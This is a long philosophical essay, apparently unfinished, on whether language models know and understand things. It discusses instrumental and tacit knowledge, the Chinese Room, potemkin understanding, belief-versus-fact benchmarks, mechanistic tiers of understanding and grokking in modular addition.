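A search engine that only matches words will list a page about Koraku-en in Okayama every time somebody types the garden's name. Directly underneath, it may list a page that wrongly places the garden in another city. Since it doesn't favour one claim over its rivals, it has no instrumental belief. An engine that shows one answer in a box at the top does favour a claim, and if its answers about gardens are mostly right, it would appear to know where Koraku-en is.

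*On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) defends the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are "cultural technologies", which help to pass ideas from person to person. The title likens them to a library's card catalogue. On this view, language models are similar to search engines, and it would be strange if only one of the two could know things.

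Paul could accept that these devices have instrumental knowledge. Language models would then have it too, but that would be much less interesting, because some simple machines would also have it. Or she could insist on the broad set of abilities in the 2023 definition. That would exclude the thermostat, which does one thing, and the plain search engine, which treats a request for a translation as a few more words to match. It would probably also exclude the engine with the box. But breadth seems the wrong requirement when the question is whether a system knows one particular fact. A person who had lost every skill except naming capitals would still know that Berlin is the capital of Germany.

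### The reply that models know nothing

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), reject instrumental knowledge altogether. They argue that when a map shows a traveller the way home, the traveller is the one who knows the way, just as the person using an abacus is the one who knows arithmetic. In their view, language models are also tools with no tasks of their own, and their answers are true and relevant only from the point of view of their users.

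Goddu and colleagues also deny that prediction can lead to knowledge of causes. Someone who sees lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red, over and over, can predict that green comes after red without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or what would make them stop. They argue that people get their concept of a cause from their own and others' purposeful actions, and that no amount of prediction can replace this. They object to the term "instrumental" as well, which in psychology usually describes what people and other animals learn from the effects of their actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food.

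Yildirim and Paul concede that it takes "a leap of faith" to suppose that language models recover causal abstractions of the world. Goddu and colleagues count three such leaps: that a model of something could become the thing itself, that detecting statistical patterns could lead to causal knowledge, and that language models are agents.

Yildirim and Paul's best answer is that instrumental knowledge, as they define it, doesn't require a grasp of causes. The traffic-light example therefore counts against worldly knowledge in language models, which they had left open, but not against instrumental knowledge. The argument about tools applies to both. But serving other people's purposes doesn't rule out knowledge. People breed and train guide dogs for human purposes, and a guide dog may well know the way to the shop. A dog also has purposes of its own, and Goddu and colleagues could reply that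 this makes the difference. The dispute is then about whether only agents can know things, which Goddu and colleagues largely assume in their short letter.

Their point about prediction also applies to only part of a model's training. Reinforcement learning scores a model's own outputs and uses the scores to adjust the model. This is rather like the rat and the lever, so it comes close to what they call instrumental. The model still may not grasp the link between output and score, since the adjustment could work without that.

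*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023) offers some evidence on whether models can handle new causal problems. It compared models with people on two kinds of multiple-choice question. For the first kind, they chose an object that goes with another, as a ruler goes with a compass, and for the second, they chose an unusual object that could serve as a tool for solving a problem. GPT-4 scored 83.3% on the first kind and 75.9% on the second, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 73.1% and 58.9%. The models were almost as good as people at matching objects and worse than people at choosing tools. This is roughly what Goddu and colleagues would expect, since choosing a new tool takes some idea of what it would do. But the difference between GPT-4's two scores is small enough to be chance. Guessing among the three options would score 33%, so 75.9% would be surprisingly high if prediction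 gave a model no grasp of causes at all, unless the training text happened to contain the solutions.

### Tacit knowledge

English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few could state the rule. Noam Chomsky attributed this sort of behaviour to tacit knowledge of grammar. W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules would produce the same sentences, so if speakers can't say which rules they follow, it is unclear what makes one set the right one.

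Neural networks raise the same problem. Budding imagines a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its behaviour may fit both the rule that pointed ears mean a cat and the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat, so fitting a rule isn't enough to count as knowing it. At the other extreme, some older AI systems looked up their rules in a database, but neural networks have no such written rules. The philosopher Martin Davies (1990) proposed a notion in between, on which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule isn't written down in it but describes a structure that guides its behaviour.

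Davies set three conditions, called semantic description, causal systematicity and syntactic structure. Budding explains them with a small imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin".

Semantic description requires that the inputs and outputs stand for something. The toy network's inputs are about the Eiffel Tower or the Brandenburg Gate, and its outputs name cities. Describing them this way lets us see what "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" have in common. They share few words, but the same fact makes "Paris" the right completion for both.

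Causal systematicity, the main condition, requires the processing inside the network to follow this pattern. Some part of the network, which Davies calls a "causal common factor", must help produce "Paris" for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location, and another must help produce "Berlin" for every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate's. A network that had memorized each prompt and its answer separately would give the same answers without any common factor. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of network by intervening on them. Suppose they alter whatever produces "Paris" after the first prompt below, so that the network produces "Rome" instead.

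| Prompt | Before | After, with a common factor | After, with separate memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in | Paris | Rome | Rome |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to | Paris | Rome | Paris |
| The Brandenburg Gate is in | Berlin | Berlin | Berlin |

This also gives Davies a reply to Quine. Two networks can behave identically and still differ in what guides their behaviour, and an experiment can reveal the difference.

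Syntactic structure concerns how the network groups inputs that belong together. Davies uses "syntax" to mean the physical properties of an input that determine its effects, not grammar. A vending machine responds to the size and weight of coins, and can charge the right price because coins of the same value have the same size and weight. Similarly, all inputs about the Eiffel Tower need a shared property, such as a pattern of activation, that sends them to the same common factor.

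Davies thought that the networks of his day did not meet this condition. They spread each piece of information over many units, and the pattern for a word changed with its surroundings. "Coffee" would produce slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", with no single pattern common to every input about coffee. The same problem would arise in a vending machine if the size of a coin depended on which purse it came from. Without a shared property, nothing ensures that related inputs go through a common factor, so Davies concluded that these networks also lacked causal systematicity, and therefore tacit knowledge.

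### Whether language models meet Davies's conditions

Budding accepts Davies's other two conditions but thinks his version of syntactic structure is too strict. Words with similar meanings enter a language model as similar lists of numbers. She argues that this similarity is enough, because the network can detect that such inputs are related and process them in the same way, even though they have no identical part.

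For repeated words, the case may be easier to make than she suggests. In a standard transformer, the first list of numbers for the token "coffee" is the same in every sentence, apart from information about its position, and the surrounding words affect it only in later layers. The weaker condition is needed mainly for inputs that mean the same but use different words. For these inputs, similar lists aren't enough. "Paris" and "Berlin" get similar lists because they occur in similar sentences, yet the network has to distinguish them. So we still need evidence that related inputs take the same route.

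Budding finds this evidence in the fact-editing experiments by Meng and colleagues. The edits usually carried over to reworded prompts and mostly didn't affect answers about other subjects (see the table's third column), so she interprets the edited feed-forward memories as a kind of common factor. She calls the evidence preliminary because a fully systematic network would score 100% on both measures, and the edited models did not. The same units may also take part in many different processes, and a common factor may be spread over several layers. The results of Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing may not find such a factor.

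The editing method gives another reason for caution. It targets the subject, so almost any prompt containing "Eiffel Tower" will be affected by the edit. This supports Budding's claim about syntactic structure, because it shows that the name produces similar activations in different sentences. It is weaker evidence that the original answers all depended on one factor, since a strong enough edit could override several separate ones. Disabling the supposed factor would be a better test. If she is right, the model should fail every reworded question about where the tower is but still answer questions about how tall it is.

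The systematicity is also limited. Edits to a sentence about the Space Needle didn't carry over to the reversed sentence, although both state the same fact. The model may have a common factor for sentences that start with the landmark, but it doesn't seem to have one for every way of stating the fact.

### Comparing the two accounts

Instrumental knowledge explains how a model can succeed at many tasks but fail when a question uses rarer words. It predicts more failures where phrases are uncommon or where a good answer would need a fine-grained simulation. Tacit knowledge explains why a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, and predicts what will happen if researchers alter the network. A model can have instrumental knowledge without the corresponding tacit knowledge. GPT-4 arguably had instrumental knowledge that a ball on a box is easier to balance, but it answered the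 question about the sphere and the cube differently. If one common factor had handled both questions, the answers should have matched, so GPT-4 probably had no tacit knowledge of a rule that covers both.

Only Paul's account requires truth. If a model were edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it could meet all of Davies's conditions for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Nobody can know that, because it is false. The model's state would look more like a belief, but Budding mentions that philosophers have doubted even this. People use beliefs in many kinds of reasoning, but they use their tacit knowledge of grammar for little besides sentences. They can also follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts to state it, whereas knowing the capital of France requires some idea of what France and capitals are.

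Tacit knowledge is no harder for simple machines to get than instrumental knowledge. A thermostat's input states register temperature, every cold room bends its metal strip in the same direction, and a single mechanism connects the bent strip to the heating. The thermostat therefore seems to have tacit knowledge of the rule that the heating comes on when it is cold. A language model would differ in having a vast number of such rules, many about things beyond its immediate surroundings.

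Budding deliberately leaves open whether tacit knowledge amounts to knowledge in any stronger sense, so her account doesn't settle whether a model knows things the way a person does. She wants a concept that helps researchers explain and change what models do, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much whether "knowledge" is the right word.

Paul's account comes closer to the original question. For someone who already accepts a reliability theory of justification, the only unfamiliar part is instrumental belief. If a steady tendency to produce p is enough for belief, then models often know things in the ordinary sense. Otherwise, Paul has given "know" a new meaning. Yildirim and Paul suggested in 2023 that instrumental knowledge may be a new kind of knowledge, and that it counts as ordinary knowledge only if it includes some worldly content. A traveller who wants to know which city to buy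 a ticket to doesn't need the model to have that content, but a gardener at Koraku-en who asks whether a new pond will flood the path probably does. The model's good record on the locations of famous gardens doesn't show whether she should trust its answer.

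## Is performing a task well the same as understanding it?

We often infer that a person has a general ability from a few good answers. When a pupil gets nine out of ten on a fractions test, her teacher concludes that she understands fractions, and the teacher is usually right. Whether this inference also works for language models depends on whether a system could give the same answers without understanding.

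### Two machines with perfect answers

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who reads no Chinese but has a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in slips with Chinese characters on them. Using the book, he chooses which characters to pass back by matching shapes, and his replies are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Yet he understands none of the messages. A computer running a program also manipulates symbols according to rules. The argument's narrow conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language but does not produce real understanding.

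The best-known objection, called the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, book and slips understands Chinese. The man is only one part of that system, much as a processor is one part of a computer. Searle answered that the man could memorize the book and do everything in his head. The system would then be part of him, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle's conclusion: "If he doesn't understand then there is no way the system could understand."

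Even if the man who has memorized the book doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that no part of him does, because a part can have an ability that the whole lacks. A bus doesn't speak Chinese when one of its passengers does. If someone asked the man in English what the last slip was about, he would have no idea, but if someone asked in Chinese, he would write a correct summary. A defender of the systems reply can say that his head now contains two systems. Searle thought this absurd, and added that if processing information were enough for a mind, his stomach would have one. But a defender doesn't have to attribute understanding to everything that processes information, and a stomach can't answer questions as the Chinese-answering system can.

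Searle's argument targets functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever material plays those roles. His argument applies to every program, however it works inside, so if he is right, no experiment on a language model could show that it understands anything. The experiments below can therefore persuade only people who think that how a program works might affect whether it understands.

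In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine looks up the conversation so far in its table and prints the reply stored next to it. Its answers could be as good as a person's, but the intelligence in them belongs to whoever wrote the table. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers, not only on what they are. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that people who say language models merely match statistical patterns are in effect treating them as approximations of this machine.

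The usual reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. Suppose that a conversation lasts 100 tokens and that only ten tokens would make sense at each point. There are then 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. By the earlier estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, so it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block can accept this, because his argument only requires the machine to be conceivable. His example shows that a machine could give good answers without understanding, but it gives no reason to think that language models do so.

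*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) turns Block's point into a practical check. Before crediting a model with a cognitive ability because of a benchmark score, researchers should try to build a system that nobody would credit with that ability and see whether it gets the same score. If it does, the score alone is not good evidence of the ability.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists address this problem by distinguishing performance from competence, terms that go back to Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student might perform well on a test without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform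 badly because of panic.

Psychologists worry both that a student may pass a test without understanding the material and that a student may understand it but fail. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models worry almost exclusively about the first possibility, and that they readily explain away a model's successes but take its failures at face value. Millière and Rathkopf call this one of two forms of anthropocentric bias, which is judging models by human standards without checking that those standards apply.

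For a time, people often embarrassed chatbots by asking them to count the letter r in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters. Its failure is therefore closer to a limit on perception than to an inability to count.

The way researchers test models can also make them seem less capable than they are. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to English grammar. They asked some models which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed more grammatical sensitivity than the answers did, because answering also requires the skill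 of judging sentences. In another case, people had done better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Too little computation can have the same effect. A model that has to answer at once often fails on problems it can solve by writing out intermediate steps. The experimental model Huginn-0125 can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. Its task was to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With the same parameters and the same question, it favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks" after more rounds.

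A determined defender could misuse this line of thought by blaming every failure on some obstacle. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models did well on puzzles such as "If ABC changes to ABE, what does MNO change to?" (MNQ, because the last letter moves two places forward). Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that performance dropped when they shuffled the alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. This reply is useful because it can be tested. If they are right, a model that can run a small program to count should do well on the shuffled puzzles again. If it still fails, they need another explanation or should give up the claim that models have this general ability.

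How much a failure should count against competence depends on how often a competent system would fail the same test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we think it equally likely that a model has some ability and that it lacks it. A model without the ability would fail the test 90% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 20% of the time, then after one failure the probability that it has the ability is

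(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

If an obstacle in the test makes even competent models fail 80% of the time, the answer is 47%, so we learn almost nothing from the failure.

Millière and Rathkopf call the other bias mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a model's success because the model achieved it in an unhuman way. A model that has only memorized a table of sums isn't competent at addition, but one with a general method is, even if no person has ever added that way. Competence depends on having a general method, and the answers on a fixed test may not reveal whether a model has one.

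### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Examinations work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this precise. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives every relevant text x a 1 if the text is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people have in practice, right or wrong. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S such that

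if f is in F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, a person who gets all the keystone questions right must have the right concept.

As a simplified example, suppose that a haiku is any poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and that people misunderstand this in only two ways.

| Interpretation | Is a 5-8-5 poem a haiku? | A 5-7-5 poem? | A 7-5-5 poem? |
|---|---|---|---|
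| Correct | No | Yes | No |
| A person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | Yes | No | No |
| A person who accepts any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model | No | Yes | Yes |

An examiner needs to ask people only the question about the 5-8-5 poem, because nobody with a wrong idea of haikus answers it correctly. The model also answers it correctly, but then accepts a poem with lines of 7, 5 and 5 syllables as a haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

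A test designed for people is a valid test of a model's understanding only if the model misunderstands things in the ways that people do. The test might catch other kinds of misunderstanding, but only by luck, because nobody chose the questions for that purpose. Even so, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same exam. The score is doubtful evidence that the model can do everything else that a person with that score could do.

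To measure how common such misunderstandings are, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts by judging whether an example fits, producing an example that meets certain constraints, and editing a text so that it does or doesn't fit. For the game theory concept of strict dominance, a model might have to invent a game in which particular players have a strictly dominant strategy.

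After defining a concept correctly, models still got 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging examples, though the reported rate is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the errors on this task so that guessing would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly said that its own words didn't rhyme.

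Mancoridis and colleagues write that no person would give this combination of answers. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers never gave the tasks to people. The post also halves the two 40% figures, but the study doubled only the figures for judging examples. The objection is fair, because without a human comparison we don't know how unusual these error rates are. The researchers partly answer it by simulating a stricter exam, which a model passed only if it both defined a concept and judged several examples correctly. Models that passed were only modestly better at judging further examples.

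Some of the failures may also have incidental causes. For example, rhymes and syllables depend on sound, which tokens don't represent directly. But error rates were also high for game theory concepts, which don't depend on sound.

Another test checked whether the models' answers were at least consistent. A model generated an intended example or non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. With the doubling again undone, the two answers conflicted in about 11% of cases overall and 32% for GPT-4o. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, the figure was 2% or less. But DeepSeek-R1 was about as bad as the other models at using the concepts, so a model can apply a wrong idea consistently.

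All of these models are old, but later work has found similar gaps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models can reason about what other people think. Suppose Anna takes a closed carton of sour milk from the fridge. One can ask a model whether she knows the milk is sour, or whether she will pour it into her coffee. On one set of stories, a Llama model recognized what people knew or believed in 99.4% of cases, but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required using this to predict or judge their behaviour. Every model had a gap of at least 21 percentage points on those stories. The gap was much smaller on other benchmarks, and on one of them a Qwen model did better on the applied questions. Changing the prompts or the processing recovered part of the lost performance, so a lack of ability can't explain the whole gap.

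### Telling a belief from a fact

Suppose a user writes, "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is yes, even though the capital is Canberra, because the question is about what the user believes. Anyone who understands what a belief is knows that people can have false ones.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, put questions like this to 15 language models as part of KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions about knowledge, belief and fact. The models were better at confirming someone else's false beliefs (80.7%) than the user's own (54.4%). The 2025 version covers 24 models, and its results support its title, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of the user's true beliefs but only 64.4% of the false ones, and DeepSeek-R1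 fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated this part of the test on ten models with openly available parameters, using 17 other phrases in addition to "I believe". On average, the models were 28 percentage points better at confirming true beliefs than false ones when the user wrote "I believe". With "I vaguely remember", the gap grew to 50 points, and with "I seriously doubt", it reversed, with models doing 14 points better when the claim was false. For the five largest models, it made little difference whether users said they were 0% or 80% confident, but at 100%, accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points.

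Nguyen and Salim then read the reasoning the models wrote before answering. In about 43% of a sample, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these responses were right only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. The models seemed to be answering a different question from the one asked. To test this, the researchers added an instruction that either required or forbade fact-checking. This table gives the percentage of correct answers when the claim was false.

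| The user's phrase | No extra instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

Adding one instruction removed most of the errors that followed "I believe" and similar phrases. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can confirm beliefs but confuse this task with checking facts. If models are more likely to correct a false statement when it comes from the user, this confusion would also explain why the models in the earlier study did better with other people's beliefs.

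Someone who tested only "I am certain" would conclude that models can hardly separate belief from truth. Someone who tested only "I seriously doubt" might conclude that models follow the user's state of mind best when the claim is false. Both would be inferring a general ability from one phrase. The original benchmark had thousands of questions, but that doesn't help when they all share the same misleading feature.

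The newer result can also be misleading, because the right answer in this task is always yes, so a model that agreed with everything would score 100%. If the instruction not to check facts made the models more agreeable, their scores would rise even if they understood nothing about belief. Nguyen and Salim guarded against this in a separate experiment, in which they reduced a model's attention to the claim while it answered. In one Llama model, accuracy at confirming false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at recognizing the same claims as false fell only from 83% to 80%. A model that had only become more agreeable would have done much worse at the second task. But the effect was small, mixed or absent in the other nine models. As a better test for future work, Nguyen and Salim suggest questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", to which the right answer is no. They also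 didn't test the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

The default behaviour matters to users whatever the explanation. Someone who dictates notes to an assistant wants a record of what she thinks, and it doesn't help her that the model could have kept one with the right instruction. But the remedy depends on the explanation, since a model with no grasp of belief would need new training, while one that confuses two tasks may only need a clearer prompt.

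### Three tiers of understanding

The same answers can have different causes, so Beckmann and Queloz look at the mechanisms that produce a model's answers. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, which Wittgenstein called "seeing connections". On their account, a model can have three kinds of understanding, and each builds on the one before.

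**Conceptual understanding** means connecting the many ways one thing can appear. A model has it when it develops an internal feature, roughly a direction in its activations, that responds to the thing however the input presents it. In a 2025 study by Tarng and colleagues, a feature for eyes responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, the colon in the smiley ":)", and lines of code that draw eyes. A feature should also respond most strongly to its own subject and affect the output. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the model describe itself as the bridge, met both conditions.

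**Understanding the state of the world** means connecting such features into facts and updating those facts when the world changes. A model with this kind of understanding would produce "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" because it links a representation of Jordan to one of basketball players, not just because the words often occur together. Othello-GPT's record of the board fits this description well, because it changes with every move and the model's predictions depend on it.

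**Principled understanding** is a grasp of a rule that unifies many facts, so that a model no longer has to memorize them one by one. The main evidence for it is grokking, in which a network seems only to memorize its training examples for a long time, then suddenly becomes good at examples it has never seen. Measures of the network's complexity typically fall during this change, as expected if a short rule replaces a long list. The clearest cases come from small networks trained on a single kind of problem, such as modular addition. They show that training can produce principled understanding, but not how much of it a commercial language model has.

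Beckmann and Queloz caution that a model keeps its shallower mechanisms when it develops a deeper one. It still has memorized passages, statistics about short word sequences and rough rules of thumb, and several mechanisms may work on the same input in parallel. Whether a model understands arithmetic may therefore be too general a question, and it is better to ask which mechanism produced a particular answer. A model could use different mechanisms for two sums that look equally hard to us, and a user who sees only the answers can't tell which to trust.

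This also suggests how a potemkin might arise. GPT-4o could have drawn its definition of ABAB from the many definitions in its training text, while a separate and less reliable mechanism chose the words for the poem. This is a guess, because Mancoridis and colleagues studied only the models' output. The tiers address Block's view that understanding depends on how a system produces its answers, but they don't answer Searle. He could say that a network with a rule for addition is still following instructions without understanding them, like the man in his Chinese room, only with a shorter rulebook.

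### Two opposed verdicts

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, accepts that chatbots have knowledge in the sense that a text contains it, but denies that they base their behaviour on it. A chatbot may correctly explain that a scholar must never invent a reference, and then invent one. People have such lapses too, but Broersen thinks the disconnect is fundamental in chatbots and explains why they make things up. In his view, more data and training won't remove it, because the core training technique provides no way to connect what a model can state with what it does. He adds that the extra techniques developers use to make chatbots behave ethically don't solve the problem and can make it worse.

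Grzankowski and colleagues defend nearly the opposite view. They think it reasonable to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to chatbots on the basis of their behaviour, as we do with people and animals, until something defeats the attribution. They are more cautious about consciousness, which they think asks much more of a system. One of the arguments they try to defuse is what they call the robustness strategy:

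1. If a model has some capacity, it should succeed reliably at every task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, since the capacity no longer best explains its successes.

They accept that this can be good reasoning, but only if no other explanation of the failure is equally good. People also make systematic mistakes. Many judge it more likely that two things are both true than that one of them is, but psychologists don't conclude from this that people can't reason about probability. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Early and smaller language models often made the same mistake. GPT-4o's failed rhyme may be a sign of an alien kind of misunderstanding, but errors like these are not.

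Evidence based on models' failures also goes out of date. Critics used to point out that small changes to a story could spoil a model's reasoning about other minds. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that recent reasoning models came close to a perfect score on the "strange stories", a psychological test about lies, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. Some of their remaining errors were almost reasonable. In one story, a father makes a sarcastic remark about a messy kitchen, and two models raised the possibility of sarcasm but answered that he had only looked at the clean part. These results weaken the critics' argument, although the published test may have appeared in the models' training text.

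If Broersen is right, the gap between what models state and what they do should persist as models and training improve, even when researchers remove obstacles such as confusing prompts. The Llama model's scores of 99.4% and 27.5% fit his view. The instruction against fact-checking fits it less well, since it is hard to see how one instruction could supply a connection that training can't. The edit to Pierre Curie's profession also fits it less well, because it changed both what the model would state about him and what it wrote about him in passing.

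The view of Grzankowski and colleagues would gain support if most failures had identifiable causes and disappeared when researchers removed those causes. It would lose support if crediting models with understanding made us worse at predicting what they do. For example, anyone who credited GPT-4o with understanding ABAB would have wrongly expected its poem to rhyme. To help decide between the two views, researchers could look for a feature that is active when a model defines a rhyme scheme, when it writes a poem in that scheme, and when it checks one, and then switch the feature off. If this impaired all three abilities, what the model states about rhyme and what it does with rhyme would share a common cause, which Broersen's account rules out. The rhyme features found in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a first step, but the researchers who found them looked only at how the model wrote verse.

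## Can a language model grasp a theory?

A scientific theory is a harder test than a rhyme scheme, which is a single rule, of whether a language model can do more than produce the right words. A theory connects many facts and rules, and people use it to work out things that nobody has observed.

### What a theory adds to a description

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is one of two special points inside the ellipse. His laws predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Later in the century, Isaac Newton proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force

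F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this formula implies that planets move in ellipses. It also does several things that Kepler's laws don't, and these are good marks of theoretical knowledge.

Newton's law is more general than Kepler's laws, since it covers any two bodies with mass and not only planets. It also explains why planets move in ellipses, whereas Kepler's laws only describe the ellipses. Philosophers disagree about what it means to explain something. Beckmann and Queloz cite some who think it means bringing many facts under a few principles, and others who think it means identifying causes. Newton's law counts as an explanation on either view.

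A theory also supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if things were different. Suppose that the sun had four times its actual mass M. Newton's laws imply that a planet whose average distance from the sun is a takes a time

T = 2π √(a³ / GM)

to go round it, so a planet on the Earth's orbit would need only half a year. Kepler also related the planets' distances to their periods, but his rule has no place for the sun's mass, so it can't give this answer.

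Finally, a theory transfers to new problems. The moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as an apple on a tree. If the same force acts on both, the moon's acceleration should be 60² = 3,600 times smaller than the apple's 9.8 metres per second squared, or about 0.0027. This is almost exactly the acceleration that keeps the moon in its monthly orbit.

### Repeating, deriving and embodying

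People who say that a model can process a theory may mean any of three things.

- **Repeating** the theory means producing its statements, such as that gravity weakens with the square of the distance.
- **Deriving** means working out what follows from them, such as that tripling the distance reduces the force to a ninth.
- **Embodying** the theory means having an internal structure that works as the theory does. A system that embodies Newton's law has states for distance and force. If researchers changed the distance state to three times its value, the force state should fall to a ninth, and the system's predictions should change accordingly.

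None of these guarantees the others. A pupil can recite Newton's law without being able to use it. A program that follows the rules of algebra can derive consequences from the formula without having any states that represent planets. And a network that predicts orbits by calculating forces could embody the law but be unable to state it, because it only outputs positions.

### The sceptic's argument

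Sceptics think that language models only repeat theories, or do little more. Astobiza (2025), in *The role of LLMs in theory building*, concludes from a conceptual analysis that models such as GPT-4o are still limited in representing abstract and complex concepts. He recommends that scientists who use them to build theories start from specific questions and hypotheses that they can test. A full argument for the sceptic's view might go like this:

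1. The training text contains statements of every well-known theory, along with many worked applications.
2. Training rewards a model for predicting this text, and a model can do that by reproducing familiar statements and solutions.
3. So a correct answer about a theory is evidence only of repetition, unless the question is unlike anything in the training text.
4. When a question is unlike anything in the training text, models fail.
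5. So models only repeat theories.

The first premise is hard to deny, and the third step is a sensible warning. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found published research that Bloom had missed. People had mistaken a useful literature search for derivation.

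The second and fourth premises are more doubtful. Even if a model could predict its training text by reproducing it, training might produce another way of predicting it, especially since the parameters can hold only a small part of the text. The fourth premise is a factual claim about what models can do, so it may hold for one generation of models but not the next.

### A rule in place of a table

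In modular addition, numbers start again after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It quickly got all of its training sums right, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the training data to get almost all of the others right, a delayed improvement called grokking.

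A table of the training sums could not have supplied those answers. The researchers examined the parameters and activations and found that the network had learned to add by combining rotations. On an ordinary clock, its method for 10 + 5 would look like this.

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per hour, and record the cosine and sine of the angle. Ten becomes 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. Five becomes 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
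2. Combine them with two standard formulas from trigonometry:

   cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.5 = 0

   sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1

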